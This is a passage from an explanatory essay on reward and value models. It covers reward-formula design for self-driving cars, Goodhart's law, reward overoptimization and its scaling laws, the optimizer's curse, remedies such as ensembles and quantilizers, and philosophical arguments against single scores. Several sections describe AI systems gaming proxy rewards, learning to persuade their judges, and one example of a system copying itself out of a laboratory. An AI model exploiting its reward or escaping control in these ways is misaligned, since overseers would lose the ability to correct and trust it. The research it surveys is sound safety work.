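Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for all nine formulas. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver and still break even. One of the nine formulas was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. These were research systems, so the results don't show how commercial self-driving cars score their trips.

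Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. A car that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. Both methods would require the designers to specify the true penalty first.

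Many of the formulas also rewarded means instead of ends. The formulas in at least 13 of the 19 publications gave points for habits such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes, although a good driver changes lanes to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the formula until the car drove acceptably. A formula tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and amount of training the team used.

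*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison of trips into a measurement by calculating how closely a formula's ranking matches a person's, and it can include trips whose outcome is uncertain. *DriveJudge* (2026) checks driving metrics against 862 pairs of possible paths for a car. GPT-4 chose the better path in each pair, and people verified the choice. The researchers removed pairs without a clear preference, so a metric could do well on this test and still judge badly when the better path is less obvious. Pairs of paths with known outcomes also can't show how much risk a formula accepts, which the two formulas that preferred the parked car got wrong.

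## What happens when a system optimizes hard against a value model?

A scoring error that hardly matters on average can decide the result when a system picks the highest-scoring option out of many. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand by so much that it beats any ordinary answer. Someone who checks 100 random answers has a 90% chance of finding no overrated ones. If a chatbot writes ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks an overrated answer about 1% of the time. If it writes a thousand, it picks one 63% of the time.

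*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers call it *overoptimization* when a system raises a proxy score so far that the outcome it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

### The optimizer's curse

People who pick the option with the highest score and expect it to be as good as its score tend to be disappointed, even when the scores have no systematic error. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With a hundred options, the highest averages about 2.5.

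*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this is a general problem. The highest-scoring option scores at least as high as the truly best option but is worth no more. Since the best option's score is right on average, the highest-scoring option's score can't be too low on average, and it is too high on average whenever errors can change which option scores highest.

The average disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three equally good options, it is 0.85. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54, and the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that all options share do no harm here, because they raise or lower every score together.

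Options with uncertain scores have an unfair advantage, as titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

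Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what one expected beforehand:

adjusted score = expected value + (score − expected value) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose boxes usually hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. Then V is 25 and E is 66.5, so we keep only 27% of the difference between the label and 45. The label of 60 becomes an estimate of 49, so we choose the box with exactly 50 coins.

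The weak point of the adjustment is the prior expectation. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. If all the scores are equally uncertain and have the same prior expectation, the adjustment leaves their order unchanged, so it makes people's expectations more realistic but doesn't improve their choice.

### Why more searching can make things worse

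Ordinary noise in the scores reduces the benefit of searching through more options, but doesn't make the search harmful. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten options has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With a hundred options, those averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8, so the score overstates the true value by more, but the chosen option is still better on average.

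Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, conclude that noise of this kind can't explain why true quality eventually falls in their experiments. Other causes can:

- *A missing attribute.* If the score leaves out something that matters, a system can sacrifice it to raise the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a problem of compression, because training squeezes many-sided human intentions into an evaluator with far fewer dimensions.
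- *Unfamiliar inputs.* Longer answers may always be better in the training data, so a reward model learns to favor length. Training then produces answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.
- *Adaptation.* People change their behavior to suit the score, as publishers did on Facebook. A capable AI system could also learn what convinces its judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

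### A theorem about missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine maximizes a score that omits some of what people care about. One of its examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's real value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement quality.

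Suppose the feed starts with 1 on each measured attribute and 7 on each omitted one:

| | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system improves the feed, because revenue and engagement quality were low and easy to raise. After the midpoint it destroys more value than it creates. Real value falls by almost 2 points as the score rises by its last 0.14 points.

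If the process settles down, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest possible level. As long as any diversity is left, the system can trade some of it for a little more revenue. In the example the lowest level is 0, so the damage is limited. The main theorem describes when the damage has no limit. It assumes that:

- more of each attribute is always better, but uses up limited resources;
- the score rises with every attribute it counts, and omits at least one;
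- the system pushes the score as high as it can go;
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.

The last condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns and the resources the attributes require add up. Under these assumptions, the real value ends up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers chose and whichever algorithm the system uses.

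#### What weakens the result

Real systems rarely push a score to its limit, and many attributes can't fall indefinitely. One of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is to prevent the system from affecting the attributes the score omits, so that every gain in score is a real gain. This is hard to do because nobody has a complete list of what to protect.

People can instead keep changing the score. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to count, because a little more of them uses few resources. Once all four attributes reach 5, people should stop the system or change what it counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the score this way keeps improving the real value up to that point, but only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Without the assumption about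 waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the theorem covers only scores that ignore an attribute entirely. A score could instead account for every attribute in a simplified way. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which a disastrous score can exist even then.

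They also have a simpler result about worlds with a finite number of states. In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The system gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash 1.0, so maximizing the score causes the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a wrong score for just one of them can still cause a crash.

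Cross and colleagues prove that a score with a high rate of agreement can still lead to disaster. This doesn't show that disaster is likely, because training might almost never produce such a score.

### Finding the peak

Researchers need a huge number of trustworthy judgments to see when a score stops tracking quality, and collecting them from people would be expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the *gold model*, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

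They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* from the original chatbot. It is 0 if the chatbot hasn't changed, and grows as it favors answers that the original would rarely give. Choosing the best of n answers has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

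- for the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The first term describes how quickly optimization improves the answers, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of n answers has these results:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
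| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises throughout, so it gives no warning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, halving β would double the highest possible gain and move the peak to a much larger number of answers. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

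These experiments used GPT-3 models, and because their labels came from a gold model, they don't capture the error that arises when people judge answers and can prefer one that only looks right. The pattern has held up, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

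### Measurements on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to study how much the training data limits the benefit. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts.

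In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The smaller of the two sets the limit. Beyond a certain point, letting the chatbot move further from its starting point brings no further gain and adds risk, unless the reward model gets more data.

The measured peaks fit √log M closely, even after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Either way, data has steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

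In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes and picked the more popular of two stories 79% of the time. Smaller judge models were trained on its choices. The writing model then produced two stories per prompt, a judge picked one, and training made the writing model more likely to produce stories like the one picked.

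Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on test pairs, but in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak score from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which normally means winning about two out of three head-to-head comparisons.

Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. One fell from 803 to 501. Further training could make a judge more accurate but worse at training writers. A reasoning judge that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that was right 82.3% of the time.

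The result for direct judges may partly reflect the gold model's preferences, because it is a direct judge from the same family of models. When a different model compared stories from both kinds of writer, it chose the story from the writer trained by a direct judge in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a writer trained by a direct judge began with the same line when the writer was at its peak. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot score variety across hundreds of them, so the gold model may itself be missing an attribute.

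Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. But larger writers could peak sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter writer at around step 320. Smaller writers were still near their best when the experiment ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect. The earlier peak for larger writers fits the argument in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

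### Remedies

#### Staying close to the starting model

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence between the chatbot being trained and the original. This makes sense because reward models usually learn from answers like the original chatbot's and should be most reliable on such answers.

The evidence that a KL penalty helps is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. Raychev and colleagues got their best result, a peak gold score of 1,122, with the weakest pull toward the starting model, compared with a peak of 357 under the strongest. A strong penalty can also keep the model from learning much, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

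KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because a large change in a chatbot's style can be harmless while a small change in some other behavior can be serious.

#### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 3, and all give answer B a score of 6. A has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the disagreement about A suggests that some of its scores are wrong. A pessimistic rule guards against this by using each answer's lowest score, so it picks B, 6 against 3.

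Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such pessimistic rules nearly eliminated overoptimization when choosing the best of n answers. But an ensemble detects an error only when its members' scores differ. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because the models often make the same mistakes. If all three models learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all score a long, empty answer too highly.

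#### Stopping early

Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but developers can't find the peak from the score they are training on. They need a separate measure, such as regular judgments by people. *Alignment via Generalization* recommends testing systems on proxies that weren't used in training, much as researchers already test them on new examples.

A fixed stopping time is risky because the peak moves with the size of the models. Choosing the version that looks best from a training run is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because part of that version's lead is luck. For powerful future systems, *Reward Function Design* argues that halting all learning of goals at a set time is too crude. Halting could prevent a system from learning to exploit errors in the reward, but would leave open how the system's unfinished goals apply to new situations.

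#### Refreshing the model with new judgments

Developers can also collect judgments on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, which addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement learning formula that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score.

They derived this figure instead of measuring it. They assumed that each round starts with the same easy gains as the first, which seems optimistic. The figure also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The judgments must also be new. Raychev and colleagues' judges saw new stories throughout training but never learned from them, and quality still fell in many runs.

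New judgments come too late to help when a mistake can't be undone. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a system that copies itself out of the laboratory. The reward function can mark the escape as bad afterward, but correcting the system's values won't bring the copy back.

#### Choosing among good options

A system can also avoid maximizing. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon described *satisficing*, which means searching only until an option is good enough. The system then considers fewer options, so it is less likely to find one with an extreme error in its score. If the threshold is very high, this protection disappears, because the only options that pass may be overrated ones.

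Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top share of the options, such as the best-scoring 10%. Suppose the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is a disaster. A maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does so 1% of the time. That quantilizer is never more than ten times as likely to pick a given plan as a system choosing at random from all 1,000.

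When the scores are accurate, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans does worse on average than a system that picks the best one. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the very best of 1,000. The protection also depends on disasters being rare. If 50 of the 1,000 plans are disasters that score at the top, the quantilizer picks one half the time. A 1% risk of disaster per decision becomes a 63% risk of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions, so a quantilizer is better suited to a system that makes a few important choices than to one that acts constantly.

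## Should goodness be a single number at all?

A value model can relate two outcomes in only three ways: the first scores higher, the second scores higher, or they tie. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that two options can also relate in a fourth way. If she is right, a single score misdescribes some choices, no matter how much data engineers use to fit the model.

### The small-improvement argument

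Suppose Mira could become a lawyer or a clarinetist. She would earn more in law and enjoy music more, and after long thought she judges neither career better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. But when a law firm raises its offer by €500 a year, she still doesn't think law is better.

The philosopher Joseph Raz used a similar pair of careers. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang sets out the argument step by step. Let A be law, A+ law with the raise, and B music:

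1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

No single score can reproduce Mira's judgments. Music would have to score the same as law and the same as law with the raise, but law with the raise has to score higher than law alone.

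*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a broader argument against single scores. It starts from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But options that serve very different values can still be easy to rank. Chang points out that a lifetime achievement adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. The small-improvement argument is stronger because it relies on judgments about particular options.

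### Ignorance or vagueness?

One reply is that one career is better for Mira, but she can't tell which. The raise doesn't help her decide because it is small compared with her uncertainty.

Chang answers with an example about taste. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still isn't tastier than the sorbet. Chang says ignorance can't explain this, because people have authority over what tastes good to them. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, the taster can add more.

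This answer isn't conclusive. Someone could easily and reliably tell that cream improves a pie, yet misjudge the harder comparison between pie and sorbet by more than the cream is worth.

Another reply is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and it may likewise be neither true nor false that law is better for Mira. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't be used to distinguish this kind of vagueness from a real failure of comparison. Chang objects to the vagueness reply because people may settle a borderline case of baldness any way they like, but Mira shouldn't choose her career that way.

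In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reject the argument's conclusion on linguistic grounds. They hold that every comparative in natural language works like "at least as tall as", so that if two things belong on the scale, one is at least as far along it as the other. If they are right, Mira must be wrong about one of the steps, but she couldn't use their argument to choose a career.

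The dispute affects what a designer should do about a close call. More data could help if the problem is ignorance, and a convention would be enough if it is vagueness. If Chang is right, there is no correct number, so neither more data nor a convention can supply it.

### Parity and the design of AI

Chang says that Mira's careers are *on a par*. Her account describes the difference in value between two options by its size and by whether it favors one of them:

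| Relation | Does the difference favor one option? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Above zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | Above zero |

Chang argues that such options are still comparable, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Mozart was clearly more creative than some bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that runs from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Critics reply that this resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, although adding enough grains does.

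In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognize hard choices and bring them to people. She would let a machine toss a coin when options are incomparable or when it is merely uncertain, but not when they are on a par, because a person can then still make a reasoned choice by committing to one of them. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an article based on an interview with her, calls forcing a ranking on such options "itself a kind of value distortion".

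*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build parity into software. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two candidates who are on a par. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most for the job, and its answer would also change how the algorithm treats later candidates. So far the project uses only toy models.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) agrees with Chang that current systems miss hard choices but thinks she hasn't shown what goes wrong as a result. He also disagrees with her about settling hard choices by coin flip. Choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can be hard in the same sense as choosing a career, yet picking a holiday at random seems fine. A useful system would therefore need to judge the stakes as well as how the options compare, or it would constantly interrupt people over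 trivial choices.

### Preferences with gaps

Mira's preferences are *incomplete*, because she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them. The standard objection is that someone could exploit her with a *money pump*:

1. Mira holds the law offer with the raise and swaps it for the music job. She has no preference, so nothing rules this out.
2. She swaps the music job for the law offer without the raise, again with no preference either way.
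3. She pays €100 to get the raise back, because she prefers law with the raise to law without it.

She is back where she started with €100 less, and the cycle can begin again.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's defense is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, Mira refuses law without the raise because she has already given up law with it, so the pump stops at step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes related replies. John Broome says that choosing law over music also means choosing law over any worse career in music. Others note that someone who keeps switching careers doesn't really have a career.

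These replies show that a system with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to lose money, but to avoid losing it, the system must remember what it has turned down. Two systems with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because they turned down different things earlier. A value model that scores only the outcomes on offer can't take those earlier choices into account.

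#### A set of utility functions

Preferences can be represented numerically even when they leave some pairs of options unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if such preferences between gambles satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, a *set* of utility functions represents them. One gamble is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

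Suppose Mira thinks that income deserves a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest for enjoyment:

| | Income | Enjoyment | Total if income weighs 0.4 | Total if income weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Law, small raise | 6.5 | 3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Law, large raise | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Music | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Music scores higher at one end of the range and law at the other, with or without the small raise. The small raise still improves law's score at every weight, and the large raise puts law ahead at every weight. The set therefore reproduces all three of Mira's judgments.

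Sets also help with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Mira can choose between two coin flips. The first gives her law with the small raise on heads and music with a small raise on tails. The second gives her music on heads and law on tails, with no raises. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't say the first flip's result is better. Yet every function in the set gives the first flip a higher average score, and Hare agrees she should take it.

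The drawback is that someone has to choose the range. Widening it leaves more pairs undecided, and narrowing it to a point brings back the single number. Chang would add that the set shows only that neither career ranks above the other, so it can't distinguish careers on a par from incomparable ones.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing one numerical reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. Even a simple reward can require many abilities in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to minimize hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it buried them, and social skill to mislead thieves.

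Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accepted that agents maximize reward but denied that the reward should be one number. Animals have several drives, such as hunger and fear. A system that keeps its rewards separate can learn several policies and switch between them when priorities change. A warehouse robot trained only on a fixed mix of speed and battery use may need retraining if electricity prices double. Vamplew and colleagues also thought that a single reward made unsafe behavior too likely in very capable systems.

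The two papers partly answer different questions. Silver and colleagues were explaining where abilities come from, and a system can be extremely able while pursuing a badly chosen number. The theorem about the reward hypothesis doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it assumes completeness, which Chang rejects. Even for someone whose preferences are complete, Vamplew's practical points still hold, because two separate numbers are easier to inspect and change than their sum.

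### Preferences or reasons?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to more than the single number. They reject four parts of a common approach as general principles: that people roughly maximize a utility function, that rational agents should maximize expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out what a machine needs in new situations. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead.

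*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses a historical example to show that a bare preference leaves out the reasons behind it. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every airplane flight would have been a series of trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that had learned only "people want ownership to extend upward" could not have worked out that the reasons for the rule didn't apply to airplanes.

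*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" that would give values and norms an explicit structure. An AI system could then tell lasting values from passing wishes and apply those values in new situations. Some of the same researchers had tested a related idea with 500 Americans in 2024. A chatbot asked participants what should guide an AI's answer to a difficult question, such as one about abortion, and summarized the value behind each reply. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in that situation. An algorithm still used these judgments to rank the values by support, but people could read the reasons that went into the ranking.

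Defenders of preferences can reply that the critics define the word too narrowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it for everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and wants machines to stay uncertain about what a person's preferences are. On this reading, the landowners' deeper preferences concerned noise, safety and travel, and airplanes didn't change those. This reply is good in principle but less convincing for current training methods, because a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't record which deeper preference produced it.

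The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing for another. For other cases, one of their suggestions is to give each option a range instead of a number. Mira's law career would get 4.2–4.8, law with the small raise 4.4–5.1, and law with the large raise 5.0–6.0. These ranges alone show that the large raise is an improvement, but not that the small one is, because its range overlaps with the range for law without a raise.

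### Deciding without one score

#### Hard constraints

A hard constraint rules options out, like Thierry's veto on cars with bad brakes, but it doesn't distinguish among the options that pass. With a 1% limit on the risk of harm, a chatbot would choose an answer with a helpfulness of 7 and a 0.8% risk over one with a helpfulness of 5 and a 0.1% risk.

Limits can also apply to averages. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm under a limit. The algorithm multiplies the harm score by a weight and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. It raises the weight when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. This is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight based on a limit that people choose.

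#### Ordered priorities

The kidney exchange algorithm maximizes the number of transplants first and uses its scores only to break ties. This works because transplants come in whole numbers. With finely measured attributes, ties almost never happen, so designers often treat small differences as ties. That can produce a cycle:

| | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 9.0 | 1 |
| Car B | 8.6 | 2 |
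| Car C | 8.2 | 3 |

If safety scores within 0.5 count as tied, B beats A on comfort and C beats B on comfort, but A beats C on safety, so each car loses to another. One solution is to keep every car within 0.5 of the safest and then pick the most comfortable, which gives B. But if A sells out, B becomes the safest car and C now qualifies, so the buyer switches from B to C even though they were never going to choose A.

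#### Showing the Pareto front

Software can remove the dominated options and let people choose from the rest. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues did this for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances, and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. Policymakers could then see what each policy would sacrifice. The chosen policy still ranks patients by a formula, such as urgency minus a penalty for distance, so people make the trade-off once and the formula applies it to every patient.

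The front can include too many options to be useful. If 100 options have unrelated scores, about 5 of them are on the front when there are two attributes, and about 44 when there are five. Wang adds that the front doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on it, because preventing the Holocaust doesn't come with cake. Comparing options under a set of weights distinguishes them better. Law with the large raise and music are both on Mira's front, but law scores higher under every weight she considers reasonable, so the choice between them isn't hard.

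#### Deferring to people

A system could act alone when all reasonable weights lead to the same choice and ask a person when they don't. This suits hiring, where a committee has days to decide, but not a self-driving car, which has to select a path many times a second, or a feed that ranks hundreds of posts whenever someone opens an app. Such systems need a default for cases where the weights lead to different choices, and the people who set it decide in advance how to weigh the competing goals.

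#### One dimension at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sorted HealthBench's medical criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, following instructions, awareness of context, and communication. Instead of adding everything up, they trained chatbots on one class at a time, changing class after each pass through the data. They used 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment five times with Qwen3 models of four sizes:

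| Parameters | Score with one weighted sum | Score with one class at a time | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 → 90 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 → 120 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 → 140 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 → 180 |

Training was about twice as fast because the judge had fewer criteria to read at each step. The gains in score are small, and the paper is unclear about their precision. It gives standard errors of 0.08 to 0.18 points, but 1.67 for the largest model, which gained 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

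Lan and colleagues explain the gains by noting that averaging makes scores more alike. Across 16 answers to the same question, the variance was 0.10 for the combined score and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because their main experiments used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and so widens a narrow spread of scores again.

Despite its name, the method still relies on single scores. Within each class the reward is a weighted average, and the order of the classes affects the result. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.712 to as much as 0.746 when a program chose each next class by testing which one helped most, but that program needs a single measure of what helps. The final test is also a weighted sum, so it could miss the kind of damage found in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where coverage of the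 criteria rose while answers became less appropriate.

### Does every choice imply a trade-off?

Defenders of single scores argue that all these methods still make trade-offs, because picking one option means giving up the advantages of the others. In their view, designers might as well state openly how much of one advantage they would give up for another.

We learn very little about that rate from one choice. If Mira takes the music job, we learn at most that she values the extra enjoyment no less than the lost income. If she chose by tossing a coin, we don't learn even that. Even a long series of choices may not fit any score, for example when someone's choice between cars B and C depends on whether car A is for sale.

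The reply is much stronger when decisions repeat and their results add up. Suppose a government spends €10 million on a program that saves one life and refuses to fund ten other programs that would each save a life for €1 million. The same money could have saved ten people. Officials may sincerely believe that no sum of money equals a life, but nine more people still die because their choices are inconsistent. Even a rough common exchange rate between money and lives would have prevented this. Mira chooses a career only once, so she loses nothing comparable by not setting a rate.

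People can also calculate the implied rates without telling a machine to maximize the result. The US lung committee, for example, worked out that distance made up 81% of the score implied by its old rules for adult donors. Nobody had chosen that number, and seeing it gave the committee a reason to change the rules.
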